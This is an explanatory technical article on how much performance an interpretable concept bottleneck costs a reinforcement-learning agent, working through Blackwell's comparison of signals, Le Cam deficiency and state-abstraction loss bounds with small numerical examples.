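# How much capability an interpretable concept bottleneck must cost an agent

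## What a concept bottleneck is and what counts as its cost

A concept bottleneck is a layer inside an AI system that carries only properties a person can name and check. All information must pass through this layer to reach the system's output. For an agent, which is a system that acts in an environment, the output is an action. An agent with a concept bottleneck chooses its actions using a list of facts such as "the door is open", and it cannot use anything else that its camera or sensors record. Developers build agents this way so that people can see what a decision was based on and correct it. The bottleneck may make the agent less capable, because the agent has to act without whatever the concepts leave out.

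The loss in capability that a bottleneck forces can range from zero to the entire benefit of observing the world. Researchers usually estimate it by training one system with the bottleneck and one without, then comparing their scores. But the gap between two trained systems can differ widely from the loss that the bottleneck itself forces.

### A Pong player with a bottleneck

Pong is a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. At every step, an agent playing it receives an observation (the last few screen images), takes an action (paddle up, paddle down, or wait) and collects a reward, a number that is positive when it wins a point and negative when it loses one. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it earns, averaged over chance events. Many papers give later rewards less weight in this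 total. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a point won ten steps from now counts for about a third as much as a point won now. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to raise this value.

The usual Pong agent is a neural network that maps pixels directly to paddle movements. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that instead starts from a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance from the ball to the agent's own paddle, or the ball's speed. An action selector receives only these named quantities. The researchers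 convert the selector into a decision tree, so a person can follow each move as a chain of comparisons. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steered right because its horizontal distance to the left flag exceeded 15 pixels.

Each of these named quantities is a *concept*, a property of the situation that a person can name and check. An agent that decides from concepts alone has two parts. A concept predictor g takes the observation s and returns the concept values g(s). A policy π takes those values and returns the action π(g(s)). Raman and colleagues use yes-or-no concepts, so g(s) is a row of zeros and ones, and k concepts can distinguish at most 2^k situations.

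An agent with a concept bottleneck must respond in the same way to any two observations that have the same concept values. Whether this restriction hurts performance depends on the task. Delfosse and colleagues point out that colour is irrelevant in Pong, while in Ms. Pac-Man it separates the vulnerable ghosts from the dangerous ones. Removing colour from the concepts therefore doesn't hurt a Pong agent, but a Ms. Pac-Man agent may fail to flee when it should.

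### Hard and soft bottlenecks

A *hard* bottleneck passes on only discrete concept values: the door is open or it is not. A *soft* bottleneck passes on probabilities or other real numbers, so the policy might receive "open, 0.83". (A position in whole pixels still counts as discrete, though it can take many values.)

The distinction affects how much capability the agent loses, because a real number can carry far more information than a yes-or-no answer. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), hard values block unnamed information but risk losing details that the task needs. Some of the information that rounding removes is legitimate. For example, a probability of 0.55 shows that the concept predictor is unsure, which a cautious policy can use. The rest may be leakage, which is information in a concept's activation that goes beyond the concept's stated meaning.

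Papers use "hard" and "soft" differently. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) reserve "hard" for models with binary concepts whose two parts are trained separately, and "soft" for models that pass on probabilities and train both parts together. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) call a model "soft" if it gives the policy an extra, unnamed signal alongside the concepts, and "hard" if it does not. That signal is a side channel, a path from observation to action that bypasses the named concepts, and a model that has one is not fully bottlenecked in either sense.

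### Where the design came from and why people want it

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design and gave it its standard form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their models graded arthritis in knee x-rays. It first predicted ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then predicted severity from those features alone. Another predicted 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and used them to identify which of 200 species it was. To convert an ordinary neural network, they resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a training penalty whenever a unit's output differs from the human label for its concept.

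Koh and colleagues trace the idea of a concept bottleneck to systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals by their attributes. End-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than those systems, which led to a belief that using concepts reduces accuracy. The definition has not changed since 2020. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still requires that the prediction depend on the image only through the predicted concepts.

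Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the design a few years later. Zabounidis and colleagues applied it to teams of robots playing tag, with concepts such as whether an opponent was within range and the other team's strategy. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained agents with concept bottlenecks to cook together and to play capture the flag. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe a version in which a language model answers a developer's fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action. They count this as a concept bottleneck whose concepts are the questions.

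The Pong player illustrates why people want concept bottlenecks. When Delfosse and colleagues read its decision tree, they found that it positioned its paddle according to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This shortcut works because the opponent automatically follows the ball, so their positions are almost perfectly correlated. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both their agent and the ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. Visual explanations of the deep agents had not revealed the problem, since they highlighted the ball along with both paddles. The researchers easily repaired the concept-based agent by removing the opponent from its list of concepts, and the resulting agent could play both versions of the game.

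People can also correct a single decision as it happens. If a radiologist sees that the x-ray model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can overwrite that value, and the predicted severity changes accordingly. Concept values also make errors traceable. When two of Grupen's agents collide, these values may show which agent misjudged the other's location. These benefits weaken when information can bypass the concepts. Koh and colleagues note that nobody can intervene on a single concept in isolation when a model has such a side channel.

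### Unavoidable cost, measured cost and compute multiplier

"Interpretability tax" is the common name for whatever a developer pays for interpretability. It covers at least three different quantities.

The *unavoidable cost* is the best value achievable without the bottleneck minus the best value achievable through it, with unlimited data and computation. Raman and colleagues supply the object this needs, the optimal policy for a given concept predictor. Write V* for the value of the best unrestricted policy and V*_g for the value of the best policy that receives only g(s). Then

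unavoidable cost = V* − V*_g.

The unavoidable cost is never negative, because an unrestricted agent can compute the concepts itself and ignore everything else, so it can follow any policy available through the bottleneck. This cost depends on the task and the concepts, not on network size, training method or luck.

The *measured cost* is the gap in performance between two trained systems, one with the bottleneck and one without. This is what experiments report.

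The *compute multiplier* is how many times more training compute a restricted model needs to match an unrestricted one. *Interpretability isn't Free*, an essay about language models, says a developer can hold the size of the model fixed and accept worse performance, or try to hold performance fixed and accept a larger model. The essay offers this as intuition, without a formal argument. Measuring the restriction's effect in compute makes it possible to compare tasks whose scores have no common scale, such as Pong and a language test. But the multiplier is finite only if the restricted model can eventually match the unrestricted one. If the unavoidable cost is above zero, no amount of training will bring the restricted agent up to V*.

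Distinguishing unavoidable cost from measured cost clears up some apparent disagreements. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), says that performance "necessarily degrades" when the concepts omit information that the task requires. Yet the best x-ray models of Koh and colleagues had a smaller typical error with the bottleneck than without it (0.418 against 0.441 on the severity scale). On birds, their best bottleneck model got 19.9% of species wrong, against 17.5% for the standard model. The survey's statement and these results can both be right, because the statement is about unavoidable cost and the results are measured costs.

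### Four boxes

A small example makes the quantities easy to compute. A prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, numbered 1 to 4. The agent names a box and earns 1 if the prize is there and 0 if not, so the value of a policy is its chance of guessing correctly.

An agent that sees where the prize is earns 1. An agent that knows nothing has to guess, and earns 0.25 on average. If the agent has a single concept, "the number is even", either answer leaves two boxes, so the best policy earns 0.5 on average. The unavoidable cost of this concept is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a second concept, "the number is greater than 2", the two answers together identify the box. The unavoidable cost falls to zero, even though the agent still acts only on named facts.

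Suppose a laboratory trains real agents on the even-number task. Its concept predictor has to recognise the number from a blurry photograph and gets the even-or-odd answer wrong one time in five. The bottlenecked agent now earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Against an unrestricted agent that has learned the task perfectly, the measured cost is 0.6, more than the unavoidable 0.5. If the predictor is perfect and the unrestricted agent is the one with incomplete training, finding the prize only 70% of the time, the measured cost is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. In general,

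measured cost = unavoidable cost + shortfall of the bottlenecked agent − shortfall of the unrestricted agent,

where each shortfall is the distance between what the trained agent earns and the best that its information allows. The equation follows from the definitions. It also accounts for negative measured costs like the one on x-rays: the unrestricted system can simply fall further short of its own best.

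Real comparisons can understate the cost for other reasons. One is leakage, where a component that predicts a concept also carries other information, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue may happen in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The agents may also get unequal inputs. Delfosse and colleagues took their object positions from a nearly perfect extractor that reads the game's memory, while the deep agents they compared against had to learn from pixels. Sometimes the test favors the agent with the bottleneck. Pravetz (2026) reports in *Prism* that a Go player won more often with a bottleneck than without, and attributes the difference to random exploratory moves that the unrestricted player was probably still making during the test.

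### Bits and mutual information

Several of the bounds on cost depend on how much information the concepts carry, regardless of how the agent uses it. Information is measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Claude Shannon introduced the word in 1948 and credited it to John Tukey, according to *Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication"* from History of Information. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. It equals the uncertainty about the second variable before learning the first, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

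If a prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, numbered 1 to 4, finding it takes two yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities. Seeing the prize directly therefore gives 2 bits of information about its location. Learning whether the box number is even gives 1 bit. A question whose answers aren't equally likely gives less on average. For example, asking whether the number is 1 gives an average of 0.81 bits. The answer is yes a quarter of the time, which identifies the box and gives 2 bits, but a no rules out only one box and gives about 0.42 bits.

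| What the agent learns | Bits about the prize | Best value | Unavoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact box | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "Even" and "greater than 2" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "Even" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "The number is 1" | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Suppose an agent must guess a number drawn uniformly from 1 to 4 after learning whether one statement about it is true. "The number is 1" gives the agent the same chance of guessing correctly as "the number is even", despite carrying less information. If the answer is yes, the agent is certain to be right, and if it is no, the agent has one chance in three, so its overall chance is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.5. The number of bits therefore limits how high the value can go but does not determine it alone.

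The capability lost to a concept bottleneck is easiest to work out in stages, and the early stages need no trained agents. The first uses David Blackwell's comparison of information sources to test whether any loss is unavoidable. If some is, the next stage bounds it. The upper bound depends on how much two situations can differ when the concepts treat them as the same, and the lower bound comes from counting bits. For small problems, one can compute the entire trade-off between value and information. All of this assumes unlimited data and computation, so the next stage examines how real limits on both can let a bottleneck restrict information without reducing capability, or even improve it. Experiments on game-playing and control agents, language models, and models that reason in written language come last, after a check that the bottleneck really restricts information, because a measured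 loss means little without that check.

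## Testing whether any loss is unavoidable: Blackwell's comparison of signals

A *signal* is anything an agent observes whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world, such as a camera image or a thermometer reading. A concept bottleneck replaces one signal, the full observation, with another, the list of concept values. The central result on comparing signals, which David Blackwell published in the early 1950s, gives the condition under which such a replacement is harmless for every possible task. For a single task, a simpler test needs only a table of rewards.

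### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

When there are finitely many states and readings, a table can fully describe a signal. Each row is a state, each column is a reading, and each entry is the probability of that reading in that state. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a sensor that reports which of two states holds and is right three times in four. An agent that takes two independent readings can imitate an agent that takes one by ignoring the second reading. The single reading is therefore a *garbling* of the pair, meaning that random or deterministic processing can produce it from the pair without any further knowledge of the true state.

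In symbols, let Q be the table for one signal and P the table for another. P is a garbling of Q if there is a table M, with no negative entries and with rows that each sum to 1, such that

QM = P.

For each reading of Q, M gives the probability that the agent substitutes each reading of P. The same M has to work in every state, because the agent doesn't know the state.

A *decision problem* consists of a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a *prior*, the probability of each state before the agent observes anything. Blackwell's theorem is that Q is at least as useful as P in every decision problem exactly when P is a garbling of Q. This ranking of signals is called the *Blackwell order*.

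One direction is easy to prove. If QM = P, an agent that sees Q can draw a substitute reading according to M and apply to it the best rule for an agent that sees P. In every state, it then takes each action with the same probability as the agent that sees P, so it earns the same on average. Its own best rule earns at least that much.

The converse is harder to prove because it requires constructing a task in which the agent loses. Liang does this geometrically. Suppose P is not a garbling of Q, and two agents must each announce a reading of P. The agent that sees P can announce what it sees, which reproduces the table P. The agent that sees Q can produce many tables by varying its rule, but not P, because P would then be a garbling of Q. The tables this agent can produce form a closed convex set, because choosing at random between two rules mixes their tables. P lies outside this set, so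 a flat surface separates the two. The surface's coefficients give a number for each pair of state and announcement. If these numbers are the rewards and all states are equally likely, the agent that sees P earns strictly more than the agent that sees Q can.

The argument doesn't depend on the uniform prior. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) shows that changing the prior from p to q has the same effect as multiplying every reward in state x by q(x)/p(x), as long as p gives every state a nonzero probability. The theorem therefore still applies when a developer knows how often each situation occurs, and some set of rewards will reveal the difference between the signals.

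A more informative signal may not improve an agent's performance on a particular task. Suppose an agent has to guess which of two equally likely states holds. With one reading of Liang's sensor, it is right with probability 0.75. Two readings agree with probability 5/8, which makes the agent 90% sure. Otherwise they cancel out and leave it at 50%. Its overall probability of being right is 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as with one reading. Forgetting the second reading therefore doesn't lower its accuracy in this task, though it would make the agent do worse in others.

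### Concepts as a garbling of the observation

A concept predictor, written as a table M, is the simplest kind of garbling, with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, use the same step to show that voting or debate among language models can't yield more information than the models hold between them. This also explains why a bottleneck's unavoidable loss is never negative, because concepts computed from the observation, hard or soft, can't raise the value the agent can achieve. That assumes unlimited computation, and a later section covers what changes without it.

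The guarantee applies only to concepts computed from what the agent observes. A person who corrects a concept value at run time adds information from outside those observations, and so does an extractor that reads object positions from a game's memory. An agent with this extra information can do better than any agent that works from pixels alone.

Blackwell's theorem also implies that if the concepts merge two states the agent could otherwise tell apart, the agent will do worse on some task. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise. An agent with the full observation earns 1, while an agent with only the concepts earns 0.5 on average. But developers usually have a particular purpose in mind, and for that purpose the loss may still be zero.

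### The common-optimal-action test

Consider a task with one step, in which the agent acts once and collects its reward. A deterministic concept set sorts the states into *cells*, where each cell contains the states that share a concept description. The unavoidable cost is zero exactly when every cell has at least one action that is optimal in all of its states. (States with zero probability don't count.)

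To see why, write p(s) for the probability of state s, r(s, a) for the reward of action a in that state, and r\*(s) for the best reward available there. The agent must choose one action for each cell c, so

unavoidable cost = Σ_c min_a Σ_{s in c} p(s) · [r\*(s) − r(s, a)].

The bracket is how much the agent gives up by taking a in state s, and it is never negative. A cell therefore contributes zero only if a single action makes the bracket zero in every state in the cell. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, derive the same formula in terms of losses. Computing it takes little more than adding up the columns of a table.

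In the four-box example, the concept "the number is even" puts boxes 2 and 4 in one cell. When the agent is looking for the prize, the only optimal action is to open box 2 in one state and box 4 in the other, so an agent that knows only this concept loses 0.5 on average. If the prize is replaced with a trap and the agent earns 1 for opening any box that doesn't contain it, the same concept causes no loss, because box 1 is safe whenever the trap's number is even and box 2 is safe whenever it is odd.

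Checking states two at a time can miss a conflict. If the agent facing the trap has no concepts, all four states fall in one cell. Any two or three positions of the trap leave a common safe box, but all four together leave none, and the loss is 0.25. Li and Shen construct a three-state version in which a controller decides whether a language model should assist, ask for clarification or refuse. They prove that with m actions, a smallest conflicting group has at most m states. For exact optimality, this is because if no action is optimal across the whole cell, each action fails in at least one state, and picking one such state per action gives a conflicting group of at most m states. In practice it is simpler to list the optimal actions for every state and look for one that appears in all the lists of a cell. It is unclear how often conflicts that only appear among three or more states occur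 outside constructed cases. Li and Shen searched for one in natural-language requests, but the example they found did not replicate.

Raman and colleagues use a related principle to select concepts for agents that act over many steps, a setting that needs the stronger condition in the next section. Under their rule, concepts should separate any two states in which a fixed optimal policy acts differently. When several actions tie for best, the rule can separate more states than necessary. For example, the policy might open box 1 when the trap is in box 2 and box 3 when the trap is in box 4. The rule would then separate these two states, even though opening box 1 is optimal in both.

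The test also shows when a hard bottleneck can round off a probability without losing reward. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that information is worthless exactly when some action that was optimal beforehand stays optimal whatever the agent learns. The payoffs in one of their examples fit a robot that is unsure whether a door is open. One route earns 3 if the door is shut and 0 if it is open. Another earns 2.5 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut. A detour earns 2 either way, and is best when the probability that the door is open is between 1/3 and 4/5. Suppose the concept predictor outputs either 0.4 or 0.45, and a hard bottleneck rounds both to "shut". Rounding loses nothing, because the detour is best in both cases. If the predictor instead outputs 0.2 or 0.45 equally often, a policy that sees the probabilities averages 2.2,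 while a policy that sees only "shut" averages at most 2.025, so rounding loses 0.175.

Li and Shen also measured the extra loss in SmolLM2, a small language model. Their controller received the text of the policy governing the request and two on/off features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express the model's internal activations using only a few active units. These features aren't named concepts, but the calculation is the same. Each response's loss, between 0 and 1, was based on scores from two human raters. On 96 states from policy areas held out of fitting, the best possible controller with these inputs lost 0.117 more on average than one with full information, or 0.108 more with a second, separately trained autoencoder. On an earlier sample of 80 states, which included areas used in fitting, the gap was about 0.035.

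One pair of requests shows how such a loss arises. Both features were off for a harmless request about a meeting and a referral, and for a request to fabricate supporting documents. Assisting with the first had a loss of 0, and refusing the second had a loss of 0.1. A controller that can't distinguish the two does best by refusing both, which raises the average loss from 0.05 to 0.3125. Li and Shen picked this pair after looking at the data, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

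The average gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the full-information benchmark picks the lowest of three noisy scores in each state, which favours scores that are low by luck. The controller's choices are based on averages over many states, so noise affects them less. The gaps still estimate the unavoidable loss directly, whereas a measured loss also includes shortfalls from training.

### Comparing two concept sets

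A developer who hasn't settled on a task can compare two concept sets directly by looking for a table M with QM = P. The equations and the conditions on M are linear in its entries, so this is a *linear programme*, a standard type of problem with fast solvers. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) describes the check as computationally easy. But the table can get large. Ten yes-or-no concepts allow 1,024 descriptions, so comparing two such sets can involve about a million unknowns.

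If the concepts have no noise, the comparison doesn't need a programme. One set of concepts is at least as useful as a second exactly when every cell of the first fits inside a cell of the second. The pair "even" and "greater than 2" isolates every box, so its cells fit inside those of "even" alone. But "even" and "greater than 2" can't be ranked against each other, because each groups boxes that the other separates. For example, "even" groups boxes 2 and 4, which "greater than 2" separates.

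The programme becomes useful when predictions are noisy or soft. Some noisy signals can be ranked. A predictor that is right 90% of the time about a yes-or-no concept, whichever answer is true, is at least as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, because flipping the more accurate predictor's answer at random one time in eight reproduces the weaker one (0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8).

Most pairs of signals have no ranking, as Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues (2018) remark in *Unique Informations and Deficiencies*. One signal ranks above another only if it is at least as useful for every possible task, so two signals are unranked when each is better for some task. For example, "even" in the four-box problem cannot be ranked against a noisy reading that names the right box with probability 0.811 and each wrong box with probability 0.063, although both carry one bit about the location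 of the prize.

| Signal | Bits | Value when finding the prize | Value when guessing even or odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Even" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Noisy reading | 1 | 0.811 | 0.874 |

The noisy reading is better for finding the prize, and its success rate of 0.811 is the highest that one bit allows, as the section on counting bits shows. The concept is better for guessing parity because it is always right, while the reading is right only if it indicates the correct box or the other box of the same parity, which has probability 0.811 + 0.063 = 0.874.

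The tables confirm that neither signal is a garbling of the other. Any processing of "even" gives the same distribution of outputs for boxes 1 and 3, but the distribution of the noisy reading differs between them. Conversely, every noisy reading can occur with every box, so no processing of it can determine parity with certainty.

Testing concept sets on simple decisions can be misleading for the same reason. Bertschinger and Rauh compare two signals about three states. The all-or-nothing signal reveals the state half the time and is otherwise blank. The elimination signal always rules out one of the two false states, chosen at random. They prove that the all-or-nothing signal is at least as good as the elimination signal in every task with only two actions. They then give a task with three actions, in which the agent names a state and earns 1 if that state is false but loses 5 if it is true.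 With the elimination signal, the agent always earns 1. With the all-or-nothing signal and equally likely states, it earns 1 when it learns the state and loses 1 on average when it doesn't, so its overall average is 0. (The paper prints −2 here, but its reward table gives 0.) A concept set that performs well on every two-action decision may therefore still fail when the agent has a third action.

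A developer can get around some of this by keeping several concept sets and choosing among them once the task is clear. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, and the available concepts are "it is in box 1" and "it is in box 3". If the task is to say whether the prize is in box 1, the agent is right with probability 1 using the first concept and 2/3 using the second. Choosing the concept by coin toss gives 5/6. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, proves a general version of Blackwell's theorem for choices like this. Being able to choose a source for each task is at least as good as having a given benchmark signal in every task exactly when some fixed lottery over the sources, with the agent told which source was picked, is at least as good as the benchmark in the Blackwell order.

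### More bits without more use

"Even" and the noisy reading carry the same number of bits. But a signal that carries more mutual information than another under every prior isn't always more useful. Rauh and colleagues credit examples of this to Körner and Marton, who studied noisy communication channels in the 1970s.

A coin toss shows that a signal can carry more information than another and still be less useful to an agent. Suppose one sensor shows the correct side of the coin 60% of the time and is blank otherwise, while another always reports a side and is right 90% of the time. With a fair coin, the blanking sensor carries 0.6 bits and the guessing sensor 0.53. The blanking sensor also carries more information when the coin is biased, unless the result is certain in advance. Yet an agent that earns 1 for naming the right side of a fair coin averages only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 with the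 blanking sensor, against 0.9 with the guessing sensor. If the agent loses 20 for a wrong answer and may decline to answer, the blanking sensor is better, because it lets the agent average 0.6, while an agent with the guessing sensor should always decline. Concept predictors that abstain when unsure differ in much the same way from those that always answer.

Rauh and colleagues' own contribution concerns *coarse-graining*, which means merging states. Consider three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. A lamp never lights in state 0, lights two times in three in state 1, and always lights in state 2. If states 0 and 1 are merged before the lamp responds, it lights one time in three in both. Merging cuts the lamp's information about the state from 0.66 bits to 0.31. But if one action gives a reward of 1 only in state 1, and another gives a reward of 1 only in state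 2, the agent's best expected reward rises from 3/8 with the original lamp to 1/2 with the merged version. Much of the original lamp's information helps to recognise state 0, where neither action is rewarded, and the lamp often lights in both state 1 and state 2, which the agent needs to tell apart.

This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the theorem is about processing a signal's output and here the merging happens at the input. Rauh and colleagues also state that the merged lamp carries fewer bits under every prior. This is true for the prior in the example, but not for every prior if the two lamps stay fixed. When state 0 is impossible and states 1 and 2 are equally likely, the merged lamp carries 0.46 bits and the original carries 0.19. The coin sensors are therefore the safer example of the general point.

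Bertschinger and Rauh show that the Blackwell order is a *lattice* with two states but not with three or more, which makes it less convenient for combining signals. In a lattice, any two items have a least upper bound, the lowest item that ranks at least as high as both, and a greatest lower bound, the highest item that ranks no higher than either. Their proof represents each signal as a solid whose points are the combinations of yes-probabilities, one for each state, that an agent could produce from the signal. If two signals had a greatest lower bound, its solid would have to be the overlap of theirs. For two particular signals about three states, that overlap has triangular faces, which no signal's solid can have.

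Putting two lists of noise-free concepts together gives the coarsest concept set that is at least as detailed as both. But if the predictions are noisy, a developer looking for the least revealing signal that can replace either of two predictors may find several candidates, with no way to rank them.

### Le Cam's deficiency

When the search for a garbling fails, the result does not show how much an agent might lose. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limit of the Blackwell order itself, which ranks signals without measuring the distance between them. In 1964, the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a quantity called *deficiency* that measures this distance.

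Suppose an agent has signal P and tries to imitate signal Q by processing P's readings with a table M. In each state, the imitation's error is its *total variation distance* from the real Q, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The deficiency δ(P, Q) is the error in the worst state, with M chosen to make that worst-case error as small as possible. It is zero exactly when Q is a garbling of P. For finite signals, *On Experiments (2025)* expresses the definition as a linear programme, so if a solver finds no exact garbling, it can search for the closest imitation instead.

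Deficiency limits how much reward an agent can lose by having P instead of Q. An agent with P can imitate Q and then apply the best rule for Q. In every state, its action probabilities then differ from those of an agent with the real Q by at most δ(P, Q) in total variation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its average reward therefore falls short by at most δ(P, Q). Wang proves that no smaller bound holds for all decision problems with rewards in that range, because the deficiency equals the largest shortfall across them. If rewards span a range of R, the bound is R times the deficiency.

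In the four-box problem, an agent that hears "odd" must name a box to imitate full sight. If it names box 1 with probability x, its error is 1 − x when the prize is in box 1 and at least x when the prize is in box 3. The worst-case error is therefore smallest at x = 0.5. The same reasoning applies to "even", so the deficiency is 0.5. In the original task of finding the prize, the value falls from 1 to 0.5, a loss equal to the deficiency. The other comparisons can be calculated the same way.

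| The agent has | Instead of | Deficiency | A task in which it loses this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Even" | Full sight | 0.5 | Finding the prize |
| Noisy reading | Full sight | 0.189 | Finding the prize |
| Noisy reading | "Even" | 0.126 | Guessing even or odd |
| "Even" | Noisy reading | 0.374 | Finding the prize when it can only be in box 1 or 3 |

The last row shows why deficiency has to cover every prior. When all four boxes are equally likely, "even" falls short of the noisy reading by 0.311. If the agent already knows that the number is odd, the shortfall grows to 0.374, because the agent's chance of success stays at 0.5 with the concept but rises to 0.874 with the noisy reading.

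A developer who knows the prior can use a version of deficiency weighted by the prior. Banerjee and colleagues measure the imitation error in bits and show that an error of ε bits limits the extra loss to √(0.347ε) times the largest possible loss. For a noise-free concept set compared with full sight, ε is the number of bits the concepts leave out. The concept "even" leaves out one of the two bits, so the bound is 0.589, a little above the true worst case of 0.5.

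*Le Cam Distortion (2025)* recommends deficiency as a guarantee for learned representations, because a small deficiency protects every later task with bounded losses. A hard bottleneck usually has a large deficiency relative to the full observation. If the largest cell contains n states, the deficiency is 1 − 1/n, because an agent that knows only the cell can't identify every state in it with probability above 1/n. With ten yes-or-no concepts and a million distinguishable images, some cell contains at least 977 images, so the deficiency is at least about 0.999. This value comes from the task of identifying the exact image the camera recorded, which few agents need to do.

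The bound is more informative if the states include only the facts that rewards could depend on. If rewards in the four-box problem can depend only on whether the number is even, the deficiency of "even" falls from 0.5 to zero.

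## Bounding the loss over many steps and choosing concepts by the bound

Most agents act many times, and each action affects which situations come next, so a concept set can cause a loss that doesn't appear in the immediate rewards. Calculating that loss requires a model of how situations follow one another, usually a *Markov decision process*.

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means the rewards and probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so an agent that sees the state gains nothing from remembering the past. Each step of delay again multiplies the weight of a reward by a *discount factor* γ. If γ is below 1 and every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is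 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

The *action value* Q\*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The value of a state under the best policy, V\*(s), is its highest action value.

### Four states in a loop

Raman and colleagues give a small example in which states 1 to 4 form a loop, and at each step the agent moves left, moves right or stays. It earns 1 for each step it begins in an odd state and 0 for each step it begins in an even one. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in an odd state should stay there forever and earn 10. An agent that starts in an even state should move to an odd one and stay there, which earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If all four starting states are equally likely, the best average is 9.5.

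| State | Action value of staying | Action value of moving either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 or 4 | 8.1 | 9 |

The one-step test for zero loss fails here if it uses immediate rewards. All three actions earn the same immediate reward in any given state, so even an agent with no concepts would pass. The test works if it uses action values instead. If every cell (a set of states that share a concept description) has an action with the highest action value in each of its states, the agent can act optimally through the concepts.

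The concept "the state is even" passes this test, because the agent loses nothing by staying in odd states and moving in even ones. The concept "the state is divisible by 3" fails because it puts states 1, 2 and 4 in one cell, though staying is best in state 1 and moving is best in states 2 and 4.

With the second concept, the agent does best by staying in state 3 and moving in the same direction, say right, from every other state. It then earns 10 starting from state 3 and 9 from state 2. From state 1, it collects one reward on its way through state 2 and earns 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. From state 4, it has to pass through state 1 first, so it earns 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19. The average is 9.0725, which Raman and colleagues round to 9.1, so the unavoidable loss is 0.4275.

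Adding up the loss at each step gives the same number and helps to explain why the bounds below are so loose. An agent that takes action a in state s loses V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) compared with acting optimally from there on. Its total loss is the discounted sum of these per-step losses along its path. In the loop, the only per-step loss is 0.9, for leaving state 1. An agent that starts in state 1 incurs it immediately, and one that starts in state 4 incurs it a step later, when it is discounted to 0.81. An agent that starts in either of the other two states loses nothing, so the average is (0.9 + 0.81)/4 = 0.4275.

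### Abstraction error and the standard bound

Nobody can trace every path through a large problem, but research on *state abstraction*, which means merging states to make a problem smaller, offers a shortcut. Most of that research aims to make planning and learning more efficient, but Raman and colleagues point out that a concept set is a special case of a state abstraction, since it merges all states that share a description.

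They define the *Q-distance* between two states as the largest difference between their action values, taken over all actions. The *abstraction error* ε of a concept set is the largest Q-distance between any two states in the same cell.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove that the loss from any starting state is at most

2ε/(1 − γ)².

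Their bound applies to an agent that plans in a simplified model whose states are the cells. The model's rewards and transition probabilities for a cell are weighted averages over the states in it. The proof has three steps:

1. Averaging action values that differ by at most ε causes an error of at most ε. Each value also depends on the next step's values, which carry the same kind of error discounted by γ. In total, the model's action values are off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).
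2. The model may overrate a bad action by that much and underrate the best action by the same amount. An agent that trusts the model therefore sacrifices at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in one step.
3. The agent may make that sacrifice at every step. Adding up the discounted sacrifices divides by 1 − γ again.

For the concept "the state is even", ε is 0 and the bound correctly gives a loss of zero. For "the state is divisible by 3", ε is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9, the difference between staying in state 1 and staying in state 2, so the bound is 2 × 1.9/0.01 = 380. This bound is uninformative because every policy in this problem earns between 0 and 10, which already limits the loss to 10. The true loss from the worst starting state is 0.9.

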